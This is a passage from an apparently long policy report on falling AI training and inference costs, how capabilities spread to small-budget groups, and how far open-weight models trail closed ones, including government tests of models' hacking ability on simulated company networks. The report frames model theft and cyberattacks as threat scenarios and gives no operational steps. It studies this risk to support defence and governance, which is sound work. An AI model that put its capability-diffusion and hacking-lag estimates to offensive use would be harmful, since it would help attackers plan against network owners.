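| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13× | 4× to 63× |

Shah added that he expected real catch-up progress to be slower than his forecast implied, for the reasons he had already given.

The date has passed, but there seems to be no published check of either forecast. A check would require a reliable estimate of the training computation behind small, efficient models, and scores on the index as it stood in December 2025. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the mix of tests. Later writing has mostly kept using the older estimates. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gave a range of 3× to 60× a year, citing Scher's post and Ho's work. Until someone checks the two forecasts, they are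 evidence only of what informed people expected.

### What the figures count

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers have found surprisingly few better algorithms, although a steady yearly factor gives the impression that they keep finding them. He thinks the big improvements were the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. Beyond those, he estimates that changes to the core learning method have added less than a tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year.

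He attributes the older figure of 3× to the fact that some improvements save more as models get bigger. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over the older design was ten times larger for models of 2025 size than for models of 2018 size. If developers had only trained bigger transformers after 2018, without improving anything else, the 2024 study's method would still have recorded a tenfold gain in efficiency.

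For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained models of older and newer designs at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, with 10^15 FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total efficiency gain is more than 20,000×, or about 2.2× a year. Nearly all of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so both figures rely on extrapolating the trend by a factor of 100,000.

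Switching to the transformer won't make a model from 2026 cheaper to match, because that model is almost certainly a transformer already. The average for 2012 to 2023 therefore includes large one-time savings. But Scher found rapid progress even though all his models date from after those savings, so something else must have made models cheaper to match, or made them appear cheaper.

Ho and Byrnes both point to training data as a cause of the progress. In his guide for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks most of it came from better data. Developers now filter and rewrite their text, generate more of it with AI, and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they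 care about. One supplier of such data, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

If Ho is right, not everyone can make the same savings. Anyone can use a published algorithm, but a private collection of expert answers belongs to whoever paid for it. A developer that buys better data also spends less on computing but more on data, so its total cost falls by less than its computing cost. Distillation is cheaper, but it requires a stronger model to learn from.

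Byrnes says he is no expert and has never trained a language model, and readers of his post disputed his low estimate of the gains from algorithms. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach's experiments hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon that the reader credited with a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that the experiments were meant to cover only the years up to 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for the period since 2018 from 3–5× to 10×. Another reader argued that reasoning training should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. That seems right for catch-up progress, as long as we also count the extra cost of running the model.

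Ho's best guess is that the total training computation needed to reach a fixed capability, including post-training, falls 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the margins of error in the studies he collected stretch from 1.1× to 300× a year. He still believes that the computation needed falls several-fold each year, because different methods and simple comparisons agree on that much. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year from that comparison.

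### A target that has stayed the same

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is a useful check because developers no longer compete to match it. According to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, the company used 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, or about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy reported that he had beaten GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours on a single eight-chip machine, at a cost of about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

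The cost had fallen by a factor of 589 in seven years, which is about 2.5× a year, or a halving about every nine months. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, cheaper chips account for a factor of about 6, and other improvements account for the remaining factor of 94, or 1.9× a year. Byrnes guesses that the whole saving came from chips (6×), better learning methods (5×), engineering that keeps the chips busy (2.5×) and better data (8×).

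The NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest, uses a similar target. Contestants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set prediction error in the least time, using eight chips of a fixed type. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Over those 22 months the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement, or about 6.5× a year.

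In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach calculates a much lower rate from the same contest, 1.6× a year, because he treats the starting point as roughly the state of the art in 2019 and spreads the gain over seven years. The contest holds the training data fixed, and he estimates that including gains from better data would raise the rate to about 2.2× a year. These lower figures better reflect how fast methods improved over the whole period, because contestants could draw on years of published ideas at once. The 6.5× figure shows that a determined group can collect several years of gains in a much shorter time.

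A fall of about 2× a year is much slower than one of 16× or 60×. At 60× a year, matching GPT-2 would by now cost a tiny fraction of a cent. But GPT-2 is far smaller than a modern model, and METR warns that training at that size is probably very different from training a model with a hundred billion weights or more. GPT-2 also came before reasoning training, and some of the contest's tricks work only on small models.

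Costs may also fall fastest just after a level is first reached, because the first model to reach it is inefficient, and more slowly later. Scher's results fit that pattern. The rate was 8.6× at GPT-4's level over more than two years, and between 16× and 26× at three higher levels over less than nine months. But the higher levels were also reached more recently, so progress may simply have sped up.

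### The price of running a model

Companies publish what they charge, so researchers have better data on the price of running a model. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracks the price per token of matching certain scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions at $0.12 per million tokens. On Epoch's trend line, the price of matching that score falls 40× a year. For other scores, the rate ranges from 9× to 900× a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, which end in early 2025, and Epoch was less sure that those would continue.

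Prices per token exaggerate the fall in cost if newer models use more tokens to reach the same answer, as reasoning models do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating the price of running each model on a complete benchmark. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

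| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32.2× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5× to 10× a year. The software result is very weak because its range extends below 1, so the price may not have fallen. The rate also depends on the score. Among science results, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest.

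Some of the decline comes from competition, which lowers profit margins without making anything more efficient. To exclude this, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so they sell for close to what they cost to run. Those prices fell about 4.6× a year in both science and mathematics. After allowing for cheaper chips, the researchers estimated that better methods and data account for about 3× a year. (They assumed that the cost of computation falls 30% a year. The Epoch estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which is a smaller change and would give about 3.5×.) The 2024 training study also arrived at 3×, but Byrnes points out that the match is a coincidence, because that figure is about training models and this one is about running them. People sometimes mistakenly quote the newer figure as confirmation of the older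 one.

Although reaching a fixed score gets cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on these benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year, because the top models are bigger and reason for longer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar range, very roughly 5× to 10× a year. It warns against relying on the earlier prices per token, which ignored reasoning and were probably more exposed to benchmark tuning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or 5× a year.

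A short run of data can easily produce estimates of a much faster fall. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, an online analysis, fits a line to results from the same coding benchmark in three ways. The fits give halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, so the estimated fall in cost ranges from about 30× to more than 3,000× a year.

### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that the training computation needed to reach a fixed capability falls by 3× to 20× a year, which means it halves about every three to eight months. The best single guess is 10× a year, at which a hundredfold fall takes two years. The true rate could lie outside this range, but the case for that is weaker. Even Shah, who criticised the high estimates, thought 3× was too low for recent models, and the figures well above 20× depend heavily on a few steep trend lines.

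The range applies to a capable developer with access to current methods, good data and the output of existing models, who wants to match the general benchmark scores of a model from roughly the past two years. It is based on models released up to late 2025, so it doesn't reflect any faster decline in 2026. For a capability level as old and low as GPT-2's, about 2× a year is more realistic. None of these studies measured a specific dangerous skill, such as designing a weapon or breaking into a network. The cost of matching such a skill could fall more slowly than the cost of matching a benchmark score if developers don't train for the skill or if the necessary data is hard to get.

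The better-supported estimate is that the price of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This range fits science and mathematics benchmarks reasonably well but is much less certain for software.

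## How does a falling cost widen access?

As a capability gets cheaper to reproduce, large companies can afford it first, then small ones, then hobbyists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how this happens. One of its examples is a program that labels the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. Training such a program cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly 4× a year.

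### The access effect and the performance effect

The model links what a developer spends on computation to how well its AI performs. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *H*(*i*) operations, where *H* depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *M*(*b*), where *M* depends on the quality of the training methods. Together,

*p* = *M*(*H*(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a developer can reach last year's performance for less money, so more people can afford to. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer can also spend as much as before and get a better model, which they call the performance effect.

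Suppose a large company spends heavily on training, a smaller firm spends a moderate amount, and an individual spends very little. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. With successive improvements, the company becomes able to, then the firm, and eventually the individual, without any of them spending more. But the improvements also let the company train more capable models for the same money (the performance effect), so by the time the firm reaches X, the company may have reached a more advanced capability, Y.

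Large spenders reach new capabilities first because, at any given date, more money buys a better model. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, that budgets stay constant, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax these assumptions. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which both widen their lead. The lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can improve them only slightly.

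Pilz and colleagues conclude that large spenders will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, and that others will reach them later even if the first developer never releases its model. They call this interval the "critical period". Developers and governments can use it to test what the model can do, fix software flaws that weaker models will soon be able to find, or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Some of this time may be lost if a developer doesn't immediately notice what its model can do.

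Better models don't always make a good defense. A very capable protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Where attackers have that kind of advantage, Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* says governments may need to buy time, for example by limiting irresponsible actors' access to computation.

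### How long a small budget has to wait

The model has no numbers in it, but a short calculation gives a rough length for the critical period. Suppose training a model costs *C* today, the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, and an actor has a budget of *B*. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*^*t*. The actor can afford it when

*C*/*r*^*t* = *B*

Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives the waiting time:

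*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r*

For a model that costs $1 billion to train today, the older estimate of 3× a year and the 16× and 60× that Scher calculated for MIRI give these waits:

| Yearly fall in cost | Budget of $10 million | Budget of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At 10× a year, the best single guess, the waits are two and three years.

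The choice of rate matters more than the size of the budget. A group with $1 million waits about as long at 60× a year as a group with ten times the money waits at 16×. At 3× a year, having a tenth of the money adds 2.1 years to the wait, but at 60× it adds only about seven months. So anyone who believes the lowest rate should think that a leak could put a $10 million group about four years ahead, while anyone who believes the highest should think it is about one year. (Either figure shrinks if somebody publishes an equally good model in the meantime.)

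The table slightly overstates the waits because it leaves out the falling price of computation. Including it shortens the longest wait for the $10 million group from 4.2 years to 3.4, and the shortest by about three weeks. A growing budget would shorten the wait more. If it doubled every year, the group would wait 2.6 years at the 3× rate.

### Costs beyond the final training run

The formula covers the computing for one successful training run, but developers also pay for experiments, data and staff. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

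| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If a follower also had to spend ten times the cost of the final run, it would wait as long as if it had a tenth of the budget. It can probably spend less, because a company's research spending includes work on future products and models it never releases, and a follower can skip experiments if it already knows what worked for the leader. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, though its share drops to about 12% without its video models. Z.ai doesn't fit it, so three companies aren't enough to settle how much experimentation a follower can avoid.

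Salaries don't fall with the cost of computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a group needs 20 people for a year at $150,000 each, or $3 million. A group with $10 million would have $7 million left for computation, and at the 3× rate its wait would rise only from 4.2 years to 4.5. A group with $1 million couldn't pay the team however cheap computation became, so it would need volunteers or AI that could do most of the work.

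Developers also differ in how much they get out of the same computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 paper, estimates that DeepSeek uses computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure may be high in large part because of its small Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other AI models. Still, a group that needs ten times as much computation as a skilled developer will have to wait as long to afford a capability as a skilled developer with a tenth of the group's budget.

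### Improvements that work only at large scale

The formula also assumes that costs fall equally fast for everyone, but some improvements, including the transformer, save more in larger training runs and may even make the model worse in small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these improvements compute-dependent, and calls those that help at any scale compute-independent.

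Sanderson and colleagues tested several improvements on small language models of two sizes. Three compute-independent improvements together achieved the same results with 3.5 times less computation. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. This fits the theory that compute-dependent improvements save more at larger scales, but the experiments were too small to show the large savings it predicts. Their estimates of those savings come from published results. For the transformer, they compared the computation used for the first transformers with that used for earlier translation systems and estimated a saving of 20× to 50×.

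*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has the stronger evidence, because its experiments measured how the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It estimates that for a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, better methods saved perhaps 20× over about a decade, less than the 32× that cheaper chips would have saved in ten years. At the scale of leading models in 2023, it estimates that better methods saved 3,360×. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study tested whether the savings from better methods depend on scale and found the effect negligible. But their data came from models that other people had built, and those models grew as methods improved, which makes the effects of scale and better methods hard to separate.

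How much this matters depends on which training runs count as small. With the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, a dollar buys very roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^16 FLOP costs a few cents. $1 million buys about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 1.3 × 10^22 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses as the scale of leading models in 2023. A group with $1 million therefore already gets the transformer's full benefit, and would miss out only on newer methods that need larger runs.

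It isn't clear how many such methods there are. One candidate is the mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. Sanderson and colleagues think it helps most in runs above 10^23 FLOP, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats it as a twofold saving at any scale. There could also be a sharper cut-off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computation to use them.

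Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which is a few hundred dollars of computation at the same prices. Developers of a specialised model like that don't have to wait for the cost of computation to fall, and the obstacles they face are data and expertise.

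Large budgets may matter more for inventing methods than for copying them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that rich laboratories have an advantage because they can run experiments large enough to show which ideas work at scale. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips. A follower can avoid much of this expense when the inventor publishes the method or when researchers take it to a new job.

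### Cheaper training may raise leaders' spending

After DeepSeek trained a strong model with unusually little computation, an early 2025 essay from Epoch AI argued that AI companies would buy more chips, although many commentators predicted that they would need fewer. Better methods make a very large training run more worthwhile because the resulting model will be better. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers buy more of it, especially where it can replace paid work.

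People often support this argument with the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. The essay treats the comparison with caution because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use. It relies instead on the history of AI, in which spending on computation rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. Spending has continued to rise since. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

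These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the spending, because investors might have invested heavily in AI anyway. The trend could also reverse. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of the US economy by 2000 and then shrank as a share, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. According to the essay, AI is likely to avoid a similar decline only if it keeps learning to do new kinds of work.

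As the leaders spend more, each new leading model costs more than the last, so a small group has to wait longer to match it. If the cost of the leading model triples every year and the cost of matching any given model falls by a factor of 3 a year, the wait grows by a year with each year's leading model. If the cost of matching falls by a factor of 16 a year instead, the wait grows by only about five months. Higher spending by the leaders doesn't make an existing capability harder to reproduce, unless their demand pushes up the price of chips.

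### Do cheap models converge on the best ones?

A group with a fixed budget can fall more years behind the leaders even as its models get closer to theirs in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this will happen because each extra dollar of computation improves a model less than the one before. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small budget.

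Their argument starts from an estimate of how a model's prediction error, *L*, falls with training computation, *C*:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The error can never go below 1.7, so a developer near that floor has little left to gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4× a year) and better methods (2.8× a year). If *C*₀ is the computation that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap between their errors after *t* years is

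gap = 1070 × [(3.9^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)]

where 3.9 is the yearly growth from chips and methods together, and 14 also includes the richer developer's growing budget. Working this through with their starting value of 10^20 FLOP gives:

| Years after the start | Richer developer's budget | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (the peak) | about $70,000 | 0.20 |
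| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 |

After ten years the richer developer spends 340,000 times as much as the other but has less than half the advantage it had at the peak. The timing of the peak is sensitive to the assumptions, and using an older estimate of how error falls with computation puts it at about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at benchmark scores, because prediction error isn't the same as usefulness. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best had moved much closer to the overall leader on a broad test of knowledge. This result is about the cost of running models, and the evidence about training cost is weaker. When they sorted models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap appeared constant or growing.

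They also give reasons why the argument might fail. It assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but a model that learns by trial and error or from data it generates itself may not reach the same limit. A tiny advantage can also be enough to win a contest.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the three original researchers and two others, narrows the claim. It proves that cheap and expensive models must converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. If a measure has no maximum, the gap closes only when performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

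The gap between two models can therefore shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a model must get every step right. Cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 1% only raises the share of correct steps from 98% to 99%, but it doubles the length of task the model can finish with the same reliability. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. A cheap model will soon be good enough for people who need short tasks done well, but those who need ever longer tasks done will keep paying for the best one.

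Convergence can also take a long time. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't match them at the frontier, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. This is compatible with the Meek Models argument, in which the gap can widen for years before it narrows.

In chess, the best programs keep improving and would beat one running on a cheap phone, but the phone can already beat the human world champion. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities are similar, such as reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. The access effect will eventually bring a model that can do these reliably within a small budget, even if the best models keep pulling ahead. They expect those with the largest budgets to keep an advantage for longer where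 success means attacking more targets or adapting faster than the defenders.

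## How soon do freely downloadable models match closed ones?

In 2026, open-weight models have matched the best closed models after roughly two to seven months, depending on the skill and on how researchers measure the gap. A group with $10 million would have to wait one to four years before it could train a model equal to one that costs $1 billion today. Most people can therefore download a matching model before they could train one, and then have no need to steal one or train their own.

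The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. It determines the free date in the formula for time gained. A small group gains about one full lag if a model leaks on the day it comes out, and three months less if it leaks three months later.

### Looking back and looking forward

Researchers usually measure the lag by looking back. They take the best open-weight model available on some day, *t*, and find out when closed models first reached its score:

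lag, looking back = *t* − (the day closed models first reached the best open-weight score on day *t*)

Anyone judging a leak needs to look forward from the same day:

lag, looking forward = (the day an open-weight model first reaches the best closed score on day *t*) − *t*

Measuring the lag by looking back uses only past dates, while looking forward requires a forecast until a matching open-weight model is released. The two methods would give the same lag if open and closed models improved steadily at the same rate. In practice, scores jump whenever a new model comes out, so looking back tends to give a shorter lag.

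GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, scores just under 152. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But a thief who took GPT-5 on its release day would have had it for more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 beat it, and a thief who took Gemini 3 Pro would still have had the better model when Kimi K2.6 came out.

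These scores are so close that the answer depends on what counts as a match. If a near tie counts, Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January, had already caught up with GPT-5 in under six months.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, it measured how long the open-weight models took to catch up.

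Individual waits varied much more than that range suggests. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI launched o1-mini that September. The method also can't include scores that open-weight models haven't reached yet, and some of those may have the longest waits.

In May 2026, Epoch estimated the lag at four months. This time it looked back from every day between 1 January and 28 May and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch replaced this lenient rule with a requirement that the open-weight model have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

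Epoch describes the four-month gap as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the change in method could explain a difference that small. The gap in points also grew only slightly, from about 7 to about 8.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag with a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the release of the open model's weights.

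| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models. Moonshot had published its weights on 4 November, and the lag had grown by a day every day since, because nobody had published a better open-weight model. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Ergo's lag is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to steal a model, since anyone can download Kimi.

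After December, the wait could well be longer than 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. To match Fable 5.2, the next open-weight leader would have to beat Kimi by 31 points, more than twice Kimi's lead over Ergo.

### Hacking ability

Among dangerous skills, researchers have most carefully measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had put it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

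The lower end of the July range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 require a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight would usually take someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

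The upper end comes from simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a small company's network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier when it was new.

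AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it's doing in a long task.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use at their developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
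|---|---|---|
| Long run on a simulated network, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 |
| Long run on a simulated network, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 |
| One short task, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One short task, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The short-task prices cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are a poor guide to the price of harder work. A thief would also pay the cost of running the stolen model rather than the developer's price, which includes a profit. Even so, at 28 cents a task, few people would bother to steal Opus 4.5 for jobs that DeepSeek V4-Pro can do.

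AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns against applying its results to other abilities. For example, open-weight models could be much further behind, or not behind at all, in helping someone make a biological weapon.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models at hacking, although it was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24%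 for GLM-5.2. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top US models averaged 76.2%. The best closed models gained full control of the target for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28 or 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April. So the lag was about three months for being able to take over the network at all, but longer for doing it reliably, because the best closed models succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

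One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But each failed attempt in a real network could alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

In its most recent test, in December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in early November, a lag of about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download had risen.

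One of the networks, Doing Life, represents a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to show whether either model is better, since Kimi's results are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% and Mythos 5's with about 3% to 56%. Each success cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

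AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it. Kimi refused nothing, so the test was close to a comparison between a stolen copy of Mythos 5 and a free download. On this evidence, someone who stole Mythos 5 on its release day would have gained a lead of about five months in attacks of this kind over someone who waited for Kimi.

Neither model finished the hardest network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, so a thief who stole it then would have gained more than two months by the time of the Kimi test, and the gain would still be growing.

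### Why the measurements differ

Some of the spread probably comes from benchmark tuning, since Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do. Developers have little reason to train models to work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, so a test of that skill gives some idea of how much tuning matters. In September 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on this test, nearly twice its general estimate from May. However, the test also depends on understanding images, and open-weight models may simply be weaker at that.

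The lag also tends to be longer on longer tasks, as the tests of GLM-5.2 showed. Small weaknesses at each step add up over a long attack but may not show in a short task. The shorter lag is the better guide for someone who wants help with one step of an attack, and the longer lag for someone who wants the model to carry out the whole attack.

All these measurements leave out closed models that developers have not released publicly. Leading companies sometimes finish a model months before they sell it, or give it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Epoch and Raschka both count from the time a closed model appears in public. A thief inside the company could take the model before then, gaining the published lag plus the time the developer held it back.

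The measured lag also depends on when it is measured, because the best closed models sometimes improve suddenly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's July test were all released before those advances, so AISI warned that its result couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the advances as quickly. After a jump like this, the lag grows each day until an open-weight model makes a similar jump, and then it falls suddenly. Epoch's figure of six to seven months dates from 16 October, less than three weeks before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Epoch may have measured the lag near its longest.

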